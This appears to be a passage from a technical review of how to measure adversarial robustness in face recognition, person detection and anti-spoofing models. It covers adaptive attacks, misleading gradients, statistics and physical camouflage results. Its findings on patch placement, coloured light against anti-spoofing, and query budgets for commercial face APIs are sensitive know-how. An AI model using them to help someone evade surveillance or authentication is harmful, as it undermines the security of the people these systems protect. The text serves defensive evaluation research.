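All these defences were tested against faint digital changes. Bai's and Bouniot's methods do not train on printed patterns, such as eyeglass frames. The results for person detectors suggest that some protection might carry over to attacks that use clothing, but they varied too much between detectors to predict how much.

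### Trained models in physical trials

None of these studies tested an adversarially trained model in a physical trial, with or without an adaptive attack.

Researchers could first test an adversarially trained speaker recognition network on *AdvSV*, which contains 314,496 recordings of altered voices after playback, without setting up any loudspeakers. But the recordings come from attacks on four undefended networks, so the results would probably overstate the network's robustness, as happened when the adversarially trained person detector was tested on clothes designed for an undefended one. A convincing test would need new sounds or clothes optimised against the adversarially trained model, with enough optimisation steps for the attack to survive playback or printing. For voices, it should also measure how many genuine users the system rejects in the same room.

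## How the choice of test attack changes the measured risk

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on both the network and the attack, so a weak test attack makes any network look safer than it is. This has happened many times with digital attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 published defences. Almost all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques to build stronger ones, which substantially lowered the accuracy of every defence.

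### Attacks designed for another model

In the clothing trial, the adversarially trained detector missed the wearer on 5.47% of frames when the clothes were designed to fool an undefended detector, and on 76.56% when they were designed to fool the trained one. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap with coloured light. The attacker shows the camera a printed photograph of the victim. An anti-spoofing model, which decides whether the camera sees a live person or a copy, normally rejects the photograph, but light of the right colour can make the model accept it.

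The team trained such a model adversarially, tinting each batch of training images with the colour that caused the most errors. The trained model misclassified only 19% of images tinted with random colours. But in simulation, when the attacker searched for colours that fooled the trained model itself, 85% of the printed photographs passed as live, compared with 100% for the undefended model. The 19% seems to include live faces that the model wrongly rejected, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but that could hardly explain the gap.

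Tramèr and colleagues observe that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. Two networks with the same design can represent images quite differently if their training started from different random weights. A transfer test can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy, because the attack would probably fail on half the images even if the defence did nothing.

A sound test optimises the attack against the complete defended system, including any step that cleans or resizes the input. It also takes place after the designers have finished the defence. If they change it in response to the results, the attacker must start again with knowledge of the new version, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

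### Too few steps or starting points

Rao and colleagues measured how the length of a patch attack affects the error rate on CIFAR-10. The patches appear at random positions. The attack uses three starting points per image in the first four columns and 30 in the last.

| Patches used in training | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 100 steps, 30 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
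| Random colours | 54.7% | 93.8% | 95.1% | 97.5% | 99.4% |
| Adversarial, fixed position | 31.2% | 43.3% | 63.8% | 73.9% | 71.2% |
| Adversarial, random position | 16.4% | 18.1% | 37.9% | 57.2% | 33.0% |

Training on random colours appears to prevent almost half of the errors when the attack runs for 10 steps, but it prevents almost none at 1,000 steps. The last row is more worrying, because the error rate barely changes between 10 and 100 steps and then more than triples. A researcher who stopped at 100 steps could reasonably think that running the attack for longer would make little difference.

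The last two columns both use 3,000 steps per image in total. On the network trained with random positions, a few long runs found far more errors than many short runs, while on the fixed-position network the two did about equally well. A sound test therefore increases both the steps and the starting points, well beyond where the results first level off.

The number of steps alone is also a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size usually stops improving after a few steps. Their Auto-PGD starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size and returns to the best input found so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if it has stopped finding better inputs.

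Forty-three models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks had an average robust accuracy of 54.84% under the most reliable version of ordinary PGD. Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size, lowered the average to 54.00% with the same loss function and to 48.53% with a new one, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step size.

Attacks that don't use gradients can also fail to find the strongest patch. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* builds a forehead patch by adding random grey blobs and keeping those that most reduce the similarity score. In a digital test on ArcFace, the attack succeeded 80.7% of the time when the search periodically restarted from a blank patch and 58.0% when it didn't. Allowing colour lowered the rate from 80.7% to 70.1%. Every grey patch is also a permitted colour patch, so the best colour patch must be at least as effective as the best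 grey one, and the search must have failed to find it.

### Misleading gradients

A gradient measures how the loss responds to very small changes in the input. On some networks, it does not predict the effect of slightly larger changes.

Suppose a network rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 5 before using it. Take one value $x$ that starts at 100 and may move by up to 8. Let $r(x)$ be the rounded value, and let the loss be

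$$L(x)=r(x)-103$$

with a wrong answer whenever $L(x)$ is positive. Every $x$ between 97.5 and 102.5 rounds to 100 and gives a loss of −3. The gradient at 100 is therefore exactly zero, and PGD stays where it is, whether it runs for 10 steps or 10,000. But $x=104$ is well within the permitted range, rounds to 105 and gives a loss of 2, so it fools the network.

An attacker can get past this by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient, since $r(x)$ is always close to $x$. The slope is then 1, and steps of 2 levels take $x$ from 100 to 102 and then to 104. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attacker can also compare the loss at points further apart. The loss is 2 at 104 and −8 at 96, so the attacker should increase $x$.

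Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can make gradients useless. A step such as rounding can leave them zero or wrong, randomness can make each one a poor estimate, and very long chains of computation can make them vanish or explode. They examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on such effects. They broke six completely and one partially.

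Ordinary adversarial training was one of the two exceptions. Its published robustness held up, which is a good reason to trust its digital results more than those of most other defences. But adding another component can weaken the defence, even when the reported robustness is high. One team combined adversarial training with an encoding that turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, while adversarial training alone kept about 50%. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist strong attacks.

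Tramèr and colleagues found a more extreme case. The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the loss jumps between small plateaus, much as in the rounding example. The original paper reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image at each step. This smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

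Gradients can also vanish because a network is very confident. If $z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the resulting probability, the gradient of the usual classification loss is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, every term becomes zero. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 model. Dividing all its scores by a constant changed none of its answers but allowed PGD to find many more errors. Their new loss avoids the problem by using a ratio of score differences:

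$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 50, 10 and 5, where the first belongs to the correct class, the value is −40/45. Dividing every score by ten leaves it unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that misleading gradients may have spoiled a test:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
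- An attack without the network's weights succeeds more often than one with them.
- An attack that may change the image without limit still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds successful inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger bound doesn't raise the success rate.

The played-back attacks on the voice network RawNet and the generated faces of Kim and colleagues resemble the second sign, because both worked better when the attacker knew less about the target. Misleading gradients aren't necessarily the cause. But an attacker who knows more can always ignore the extra information, so in both cases that attacker must have a stronger attack available than the one tested.

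### Running several attacks

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, the set of attacks used by the RobustBench leaderboard. It runs Auto-PGD with two losses, a third gradient attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so still works when gradients are misleading. The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommend it as a minimum test. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic procedure can replace an attack tailored to the defence, since no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences they studied. The leaderboard of AutoAttack results also allows for stronger attacks by listing the best known accuracy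 for each model beside the AutoAttack result (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022).

AutoAttack searches for small changes, so a researcher would have to adapt it for eyeglass frames or masks, but could keep its rule of counting a failure whenever any attack works. In the ArcFace retest of DOA, four eyeglass attacks had dodging rates between 67.4% and 95.5%. Under that rule, the combined rate would be at least 95.5%.

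### Position, shape and size

A test can also be too easy because the researcher fixes something an attacker could choose, such as the position of a patch. The grey forehead patch worked almost as well after its upper part was trimmed, but removing its lower edge, just above the eyebrows, almost eliminated the effect. A defence tested only with patches near the hairline would therefore seem highly effective, even if a lower patch could defeat it.

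Earlier experiments found similar effects for the size and type of object. DOA failed against large patches and most face masks. A sound test lets the attack search over positions, includes objects larger than those used in training, and reports results for each object separately.

The measured risk also depends on the camera's position. In a physical trial with a printed patch, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that average precision rose from 60 to 85 as the distance increased to 9 metres. Defences did worst within 30 degrees of a frontal view, where average precision was 30–50% lower than at other angles. A trial held mostly at long range or from the side would make the same defence look much better.

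A test can also give the attacker too much freedom. Someone wearing a printed patch can't redesign it whenever the camera angle changes, so *AdvScene* (2026) keeps one patch fixed and varies the view in a digital reconstruction of a real scene. For a single wearer, this is a fairer test than allowing a new pattern for every image, provided the attacker optimised the patch for a wide range of views beforehand.

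### Attacks unlike the training attack

Testing a network only on the kind of change it trained on can understate its risk from physical attacks. For example, networks trained on small digital changes still did badly against attacks using eyeglass frames. A claim of robustness within a stated bound isn't disproved when the network fails outside it, but the claim doesn't extend to cameras, where nothing keeps an attacker's changes within that bound.

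*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) that directly tested how the choice of attack changes the measured risk. Entrants received images made with ten attacks, and the final test used four, three of them new to the entrants. All the attacks were digital, and the gradient-based ones were computed on an ArcFace network outside the competition.

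Only one of the four entries in the recognition track used adversarial training with PGD, and it came last, with an overall attack success rate (ASR) of 52.5%. The winner, a FaceNet model that blurs each image first, had an ASR of 30.84%. The table compares the two. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equal shares of pairs, so guessing would give 50%.

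| Attack | Winner, ASR | PGD entry, ASR | Winner, equal error rate | PGD entry, equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.11% | 39.24% |
| Grid of black lines, dodging | 71.09% | 53.83% | 24.17% | 42.82% |
| Altered high-order bits, dodging | 81.75% | 94.98% | 22.89% | 55.49% |
| PI-FGSM, dodging | 40.63% | 41.15% | 11.68% | 39.74% |
| SI-FGSM, dodging | 14.00% | 41.30% | 6.46% | 39.78% |
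| PI-FGSM, impersonation | 19.84% | 46.82% | 7.09% | 41.09% |
| SI-FGSM, impersonation | 6.10% | 47.08% | 4.48% | 41.15% |

The PGD entry was barely better than guessing even without an attack. The two gradient-based attacks, PI-FGSM and SI-FGSM, raised its equal error rate by less than two points, so most of its failures were probably ordinary recognition errors. Its last place is therefore weak evidence against adversarial training in general. Tremoço and colleagues attribute the low ranking to implementation details and a poor match with the test attacks.

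All four entries did badly against the black grid and the altered bits, even though neither attack needs optimisation. But both attacks remove or distort a lot of information, so some of these errors might have been unavoidable. The winner's low rates against the gradient-based attacks need a harder test, because nobody optimised an attack against its blurring step.

### Physical attacks from 2025 and 2026

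Several recent physical attacks don't look much like the rectangular patches or faint changes that networks usually see in adversarial training. None of the four papers below reports a test on an adversarially trained model.

Designing the grey forehead patch took about 10,000 queries to an ArcFace network. Ten people then wore a printed version, and ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames. FaceNet, which was not used in the design, misidentified them in 92% to 99%. FaceNet may simply be sensitive to changes to the forehead, since digitally adding a piece of someone else's forehead fooled it 68.2% of the time.

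Borsukiewicz and colleagues painted stripes and chevrons across the faces of 20 people. Their most effective pattern lowered average recognition accuracy across ten networks from 99.5% to 80.2%, while a random pattern lowered it to 94.9%. Accuracy fell to 48.7% for one version of FaceNet but stayed above 90% for all the networks based on transformers, a newer design.

Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, displayed a patch on a smartphone held near the mouth. They optimised it on three openly available face recognition networks and tested it on a commercial camera with five volunteers. Two versions of the patch caused misidentification in 48% and 56% of attempts, compared with 24% to 28% for older attacks shown on the same screen. The camera's internal defences are unknown.

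In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) place a sheet of glass in front of the camera so that it reflects another person's face from a tablet. The glass reflects about 9% of the light, but a tablet ten times as bright as the face behind the glass contributes about half of the image. The reflection changes large areas of the image by a large amount, which neither ℓ∞ training nor rectangle training covers. At a threshold with a 5% false match rate, ArcFace accepted up to 32.75% of frames as somebody else. Most matched a third person, and only 6.73% matched the face on the tablet. The faces behind the glass were photographs on a laptop screen, so the attack still needs to be tested with real people.

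These results can't be used to estimate how vulnerable a model remains after adversarial training. The training might stop some of these attacks, and researchers could test this by redesigning each attack against an adversarially trained network.

### How much attackers really know

Most of the tests described above as sound give the attacker the network's weights. Someone trying to get past an office door camera rarely has them, so these tests may greatly overstate the everyday risk. In the FACESEC tests, for example, stickers fooled FaceNet on every photograph when the attacker had full knowledge of the system, and on 1% when the attacker had none.

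Commercial systems were also harder to fool than research models. Cao and colleagues took 500 photographs under randomly coloured light and submitted them to two commercial anti-spoofing services, which accepted 10.6% and 3.2% as live. One service required the area around the face to be visible, which exposed the edges of the paper, and the other often rejected images taken in coloured light. Access limits prevented the team from optimising the colours for these services, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

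An attacker doesn't always need full knowledge of the model, however. The smartphone patch fooled a commercial camera about half the time, although the team had only open models to work with. The test involved five volunteers and one camera, far too few to estimate a general rate, but it shows that keeping a model's weights secret doesn't guarantee safety.

An attacker may also be able to query the system. Tramèr and colleagues note that an attack using only the model's final decision can match a gradient attack if it runs long enough. Commercial services limit the query rate. According to the forehead patch paper, Microsoft's Azure Face allows 20 requests a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default on paid tiers. At those rates, 10,000 queries would take over eight hours on the free tier and about 17 minutes on a paid one. A ZOO attack's five million queries would take nearly six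 days even at the paid rate. Such limits stop the least efficient attacks but only delay the others. A door camera that locks after a few failures gives much better protection, unless the attacker can buy the same camera model and practise on it.

Some systems use weights that are already public. The adversarially trained detector in the clothing trial is public, and many products build on open face networks. A leak would give attackers the weights of a private network too. Attack tests cannot estimate how likely a leak is, because that depends on the operator's security.

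Many attackers may never use white-box attacks. Cao and colleagues surveyed 40 people working in industry, recruited through an online platform, and 98% thought visible attacks such as coloured light or patches were easier to carry out than faint digital changes. The sample is small, but the result is plausible and fits the masks and held-up pictures in the fraud attempts that NIST records. For an operator, easy attacks on the complete system are therefore at least as important to test as white-box ones.

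Athalye and colleagues suggest that a credible test should at least let the attacker know the network's design and training method and query the network. This seems a reasonable minimum for a network whose weights are private. It also rules out the common shortcut of testing an adversarially trained network only with attacks computed on undefended ones, because an attacker who knows about the training can train a substitute in the same way. White-box results are still needed for any network with public weights, and for a private one they show how much of its safety depends on keeping the weights secret.

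## How metrics, samples and simulation change the measured risk

Two researchers who run the same attack on the same network can report very different risks. One may count all errors while the other counts only those the attack caused, or one may film two people while the other simulates two hundred.

### One result, several numbers

Suppose a network identifies 70 of 100 photographs correctly without an attack and 40 under attack. With clean accuracy $c=0.70$ and robust accuracy $r=0.40$, a paper could report any of these figures:

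| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy | $c-r$ | 30 points |
| Error under attack | $1-r$ | 60% |
| Share of recognised photographs lost | $(c-r)/c$ | 43% |

The 43% figure is correct only if the network gets no photograph right under attack that it first got wrong. If there were five such photographs, the network would still get only 35 of the original 70 right, and the correct figure would be 50%. To calculate it accurately, a researcher has to compare the network's answers with and without the attack for each photograph.

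The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two networks. Suppose an attack lowers network A's accuracy from 95% to 50% and network B's from 60% to 45%. B ranks higher by the drop in accuracy (15 points against 45), but A ranks higher by accuracy under attack and is also far more accurate without one. A network that gave every photograph the same label would show no drop, because an attack could not change its output.

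An operator who wants to know how often the system fails needs the error rates with and without an attack. The share of initially correct decisions that become errors is better for judging the attack's effect. Tong and colleagues counted every error under attack, while Kimhi and colleagues counted only images that the network classified correctly without the patch. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* also starts from correct decisions. It counts a dodge only if the system matched the wearer's original photograph, and an impersonation only if the system had told the two people apart.

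### Repeated attempts and video frames

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The same average attack success rate (ASR) of 10% per try can mean different risks over five tries. If every attacker has a 10% chance per try, each has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. If one attacker in ten always succeeds and the others never do, the share who succeed stays at 10%. If half of the attackers have a 20% chance per try and the other half have none, the share is 34%. Distinguishing between these cases requires results for each person.

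A door camera usually records many frames per attempt, and its software needs a rule for combining them. The table gives the chance of a successful impersonation when each of ten frames has a 10% chance of matching the victim.

| Rule | Frames independent | All frames give the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if any frame matches | 65% | 10% |
| Accept if at least six match | 0.015% | 10% |

In real video, an attack tends to succeed or fail on neighbouring frames together, so the success rate per frame can't be read as the share of attackers who gain entry.

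Repetition works against someone hiding from a camera, because they have to escape detection every time. In a trial by Zhang and colleagues, clothes optimised against the adversarially trained detector hid the wearer on 76.56% of frames. If frames were independent, the wearer would have only a 7% chance of staying hidden for ten in a row. But the detector's misses cluster at certain angles, so a person who keeps facing the camera might stay hidden for much longer. How much this matters depends on the system, since a single good frame may be enough to search for a face, while an alarm might require several detections in a row.

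### Averages over conditions and people

*Controllable Evaluation* uses a face simulator to show how much test conditions can change an average. It renders 200 faces under 188 conditions each, for a total of 37,600 images. The conditions tilt or turn the head by up to 15 degrees and move the light from one side to the other, and 108 of them combine tilt, turn and lighting changes.

The table lists impersonation rates for simulated eyeglasses on faces from the LFW collection. The attacker had the weights of the target network, CosFace, which was undefended in this test.

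| Attack | Head tilted | Head turned | Light moved | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 61.32% | 83.80% | 95.52% | 31.08% |
| EOT | 75.71% | 97.53% | 96.19% | 59.71% |
| GenAP | 69.45% | 94.73% | 98.14% | 48.34% |
| Face3DAdv | 87.19% | 98.13% | 98.62% | 72.15% |

MIM's success rate would be about 96% in a test that varied only the lighting, and 31% in one that varied all the conditions together. The four attacks look almost equally dangerous under changing light, but under the combined conditions the best succeeds more than twice as often as the worst.

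The combined conditions had the opposite effect on dodging. MIM glasses designed on CosFace and used against ArcFace succeeded 27.37% of the time when the head turned and 68.32% when all the conditions varied. Difficult conditions make any match less likely, so impersonation becomes harder and dodging easier. Some of these dodges might have happened without the glasses. A trial under deliberately difficult conditions is therefore not necessarily a demanding test of the defence.

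Averages over people can mislead in the same way. When Sharif and colleagues tried impersonation on their larger network, the three wearers succeeded in 100%, 16% and 100% of photographs. The mean of 72% would be a poor guide to whether wearer B, or somebody like A, could get past a particular door. Averages over viewing angles can also mislead, since a person can often choose which way to face.

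### How many pictures and how many people

If a network identifies 36 of 40 images correctly, its measured accuracy is 90%, but its true accuracy could be quite different. A common way to estimate the plausible range is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured share, $n$ the number of images, and $z=1.96$ for a range that should contain the true value in about 95% of such tests. For 36 correct results out of 40, the range is 77% to 96%, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 23%. The best DOA result on stop signs, 90.5% accuracy on 40 signs, has about this much uncertainty. Narrowing the range to about three percentage points either side would take nearly 400 independent images.

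A result of zero also needs careful interpretation. In the FACESEC tests, stickers designed without knowledge of the target never fooled ArcFace50 on 100 photographs. As a rule of thumb, zero successes in $n$ independent attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about $3/n$, which is 3% here. At that rate, an attacker who could try a thousand times would succeed about 30 times on average.

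These calculations treat every image as new evidence, which video frames are not. If a test has $m$ frames of each person and the results for one person's frames have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent frames that would carry the same information is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The clothing trial used two actors and probably 128 frames for each set of clothes, or 64 per actor. If the correlation between frames of the same actor was only 0.1, the 128 frames carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. The uncertainty range around the 76.56% success rate then widens from 69–83% to about 53–90%. Adding actors would narrow it, but adding frames of the same two wouldn't help much, because at this correlation the effective number of independent frames can never exceed 20.

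The correlation of 0.1 is only an example, and the formula can't correct for who the actors were. Both actors were 22 to 28 years old and 178 to 188 centimetres tall, so the 76.56% may not hold for children or shorter adults.

Picking the best result from many tests adds a further error. If 1,000 different patterns each hid a person 50% of the time and a researcher tried each one on 240 images, the best would probably score around 60% by luck alone. The researcher can correct for this by testing the chosen pattern again on new images. The same applies to a defender who picks the best of many trained networks.

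### Does a simulated attack give a lower bound?

Wu and colleagues, like Tong and colleagues, treat robustness against simulated objects as a lower bound on robustness against real ones, because real attacks face more constraints.

Let $S$ be the set of images that the simulated attacker could produce from a photograph, and $P$ the set that the physical attacker could produce. Let $R(S)$ be the share of photographs that the network classifies correctly whichever image from $S$ the attacker picks. If every image in $P$ is also in $S$, the physical attacker has no option that the simulated one lacks, so

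$$R(S)\le R(P)$$

This is correct, but nobody measures $R(S)$. An attack with a limited number of steps finds only some of the images that fool the network, so the measured accuracy $\hat R(S)$ is at least as high as $R(S)$ and may be much higher. Suppose the true worst case in simulation is 40% accuracy, the best physical attack reduces accuracy to 55%, and a short simulated search measures 70%. The inequality holds because 40% is below 55%, but the published 70% overstates accuracy under physical attack by 15 points. Errors rose sharply when Rao and colleagues extended their patch attack from 100 steps to 1,000, so a gap of this size is plausible.

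The assumption that $S$ contains $P$ can also fail. Many simulations paste flat frames onto a sharp photograph taken from the front. They cannot produce the turned head, blurred face or shadow under the frames that a real camera may record, and these changes can cause errors of their own.

An attack that uses a fixed pattern is usually weaker in reality than in simulation. VentureBeat reported on an adversarial T-shirt from Northeastern University and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab that fooled the person detector YOLOv2 up to 79% of the time digitally and 63% physically. A researcher at Two Six Technologies designed one attack for duct tape and another for cardboard squares worn on the body. Both failed in photographs because the simulation hadn't captured how objects bend, wrap and cast shadows on a person.

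Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that face paint reduced accuracy less in a physical trial than in edited photographs. They optimised their patterns by blending them into photographs at 40% opacity, and the best chevron pattern left one FaceNet network with 0.6% accuracy. In the physical trial, the most effective pattern left a version of FaceNet with 48.7%. The patterns and networks may not be the same in both tests, so the difference between these figures is only a rough guide.

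They also used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to paint patterns onto 92 photographs of 32 people. These pictures looked more realistic, although the generator sometimes changed the angle, width or colour of the stripes. An image generator may also change the face underneath, and any recognition errors this caused would count as successes for the paint in a simulated test. Having the generator redraw the same faces without paint would separate the effect of the paint from the effect of the redrawing.

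### A defence that did well only in simulation

Simulation did not exaggerate every attack by a similar amount in the clothing trial by Zhang and colleagues, so its ranking of the defences was unreliable. The discrepancy was clearest for Jedi, the defence that paints over irregular areas.

The table covers the shared clothes (optimised against three detectors at once) and the clothes optimised against the adversarially trained detector. Higher average precision (AP) and a lower attack success rate (ASR) indicate a stronger defence.

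| Defence | Shared set, simulated AP | Shared set, worn ASR | Set for trained detector, simulated AP | Set for trained detector, worn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 96.09% | 4.40 | 67.97% |
| Adversarial training | 11.08 | 64.84% | 5.97 | 76.56% |
| Jedi | 17.24 | 87.50% | 24.18 | 83.59% |
| FNC | 3.71 | 98.44% | 22.30 | 46.88% |
| IDBD | 0.76 | 69.53% | 5.05 | 50.78% |

In simulation, Jedi had the highest AP of the nine defences against both sets of clothes. When the actors wore the shared set, it came fifth, and the attack succeeded on 87.50% of frames. Against the other set, it came last and did worse than no defence. Against clothes optimised for FNC, it also did worse than no defence, with an ASR of 96.88% compared with 78.12%, although its AP in simulation was higher (8.04 compared with 1.94).

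Zhang and colleagues attribute Jedi's good scores in simulation to unrealistic rendering. Jedi sometimes did harm, perhaps because it paints over so much of a real outfit that too little of the person remains visible to the detector.

Like Jedi, FNC and IDBD changed rank. Against the shared set, FNC fell from third in simulation to last when the set was worn, and IDBD rose from sixth to second. Seven of the nine simulated scores were below 4, so the order among those seven probably meant little. Adversarial training was in the top two in both rankings.

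This result shows that simulated rankings can't always be trusted, but it is only weak evidence against the lower-bound argument. Jedi's AP of 17.24 is very poor, so it never looked safe in simulation. AP also can't be converted into ASR, so the two tests don't show whether the real attack was stronger. Testing both versions with the same success criterion would show this.

### A face simulator checked against printed glasses

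The team behind the face simulator compared success rates in simulation and in the physical world, at least for undefended networks. They assigned each of five volunteers a victim from LFW and photographed the volunteers under natural light. They then used the simulator to design glasses for each volunteer, 3D-printed them and attached them to the volunteers' faces. The volunteers tried to reproduce the head positions and lighting from the simulation.

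The physical target was CosFace. The simulated rates below are for glasses optimised on CosFace itself, which seems the closest comparison.

| Condition | GenAP, simulated | GenAP, worn | Face3DAdv, simulated | Face3DAdv, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head tilted | 69.45% | 42.43% | 87.19% | 64.62% |
| Head turned | 94.73% | 53.50% | 98.13% | 69.37% |
| Light moved | 98.14% | 57.70% | 98.62% | 72.40% |

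The attacks and the conditions ranked in the same order in simulation as in the physical trial. Face3DAdv beat GenAP under every condition, and both attacks succeeded least often when the head was tilted. The paper concludes that the simulator approximates physical performance well. This seems fair for the order but too generous for the success rates, which were 23 to 41 percentage points lower on real faces. Some of the gap may come from differences in the faces tested, since the simulation used many more than the five in the physical trial.

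The gap between simulated and physical rates varies too much to support a standard discount. With the head turned, the physical rate was 71% of the simulated one for Face3DAdv and 56% for GenAP. For the T-shirt it was about 80%. All of these tests used undefended models. A pattern designed to fool an adversarially trained model may have stronger contrast and survive printing better, so applying any of these discounts to DOA's simulated 14.1% residual vulnerability would be a guess.

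The volunteers also tried the glasses against a commercial anti-spoofing service. Face3DAdv glasses passed 85.52% of the time and GenAP glasses 5.11%. When the attacker's head was turned, the two attacks had fooled CosFace at fairly similar rates, 69% for Face3DAdv and 54% for GenAP. If passing the anti-spoofing check is independent of fooling CosFace, the attacker would get past both about 59% of the time with Face3DAdv and 3% with GenAP. A success rate for the whole system is therefore much more useful to an operator than one for a single component.

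### Project noRecognition

Bill Swearingen, a security researcher in Kansas City, presented Project noRecognition in August 2026. The project designs clothing patterns that should stop camera software from detecting the wearer, who still appears in the footage. According to TechSpot, Swearingen has run about 31 million tests. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that 1,138 backers had pledged $194,103 by early September for T-shirts, hoodies and neck gaiters printed with the patterns.

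hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell*, a second-hand summary of the project's research, gives some of the simulated results. Patterns covering a whole garment hid the person in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%) against a detector that Swearingen had extracted from a commercial surveillance camera. If the tests were independent, this is compatible with a true simulated rate of 55% to 68%. Against YOLOv5, a widely used open detector, the rate was 90%.

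The project sensibly tests patterns on people it did not use to design them. It also subtracts how often a plain black garment of the same size hides the wearer. If the black garment hides someone 10% of the time and the pattern 65%, the pattern scores 55 percentage points. This is the right figure for judging the pattern, although the wearer still goes undetected 65% of the time.

The project reports results from the camera angle that is worst for the wearer, which guards against overstating how well a hoodie works. An operator needs the results from the angle at which the clothes work best.

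*Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026) describes "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use". The summary by hamradio.my lists likely causes, such as folds in the fabric and the loss of fine detail at a distance, but gives no success rate for clothes that someone wore. The size of the gap is therefore unclear, and the 61.7% shouldn't be taken as the chance that a printed hoodie works.

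The summary lists eleven ordinary detectors and recognition models and does not mention adversarial training. Even a reliable success rate for physical attacks on these systems would measure their vulnerability without that defence.

### What a report should state

A report on residual vulnerability should give:

- the attacker's goal, what they know about the defended model, and how long and from how many starting points the attack searched
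- the number of successes and the total, and whether the total includes inputs that the model got wrong without an attack
- error rates without an attack and with a plain version of the same object, plus the threshold, TAR and FAR for verification
- the number of people, the number of images of each, and an uncertainty range that takes repeated images into account
- results for each object, person, angle and distance, with the worst case for the defender
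- success per attempt and the number of attempts the system allows, or the rule it uses to combine video frames
- whether the attack was digital, simulated or physical, and results on the same scale if the team tested more than one
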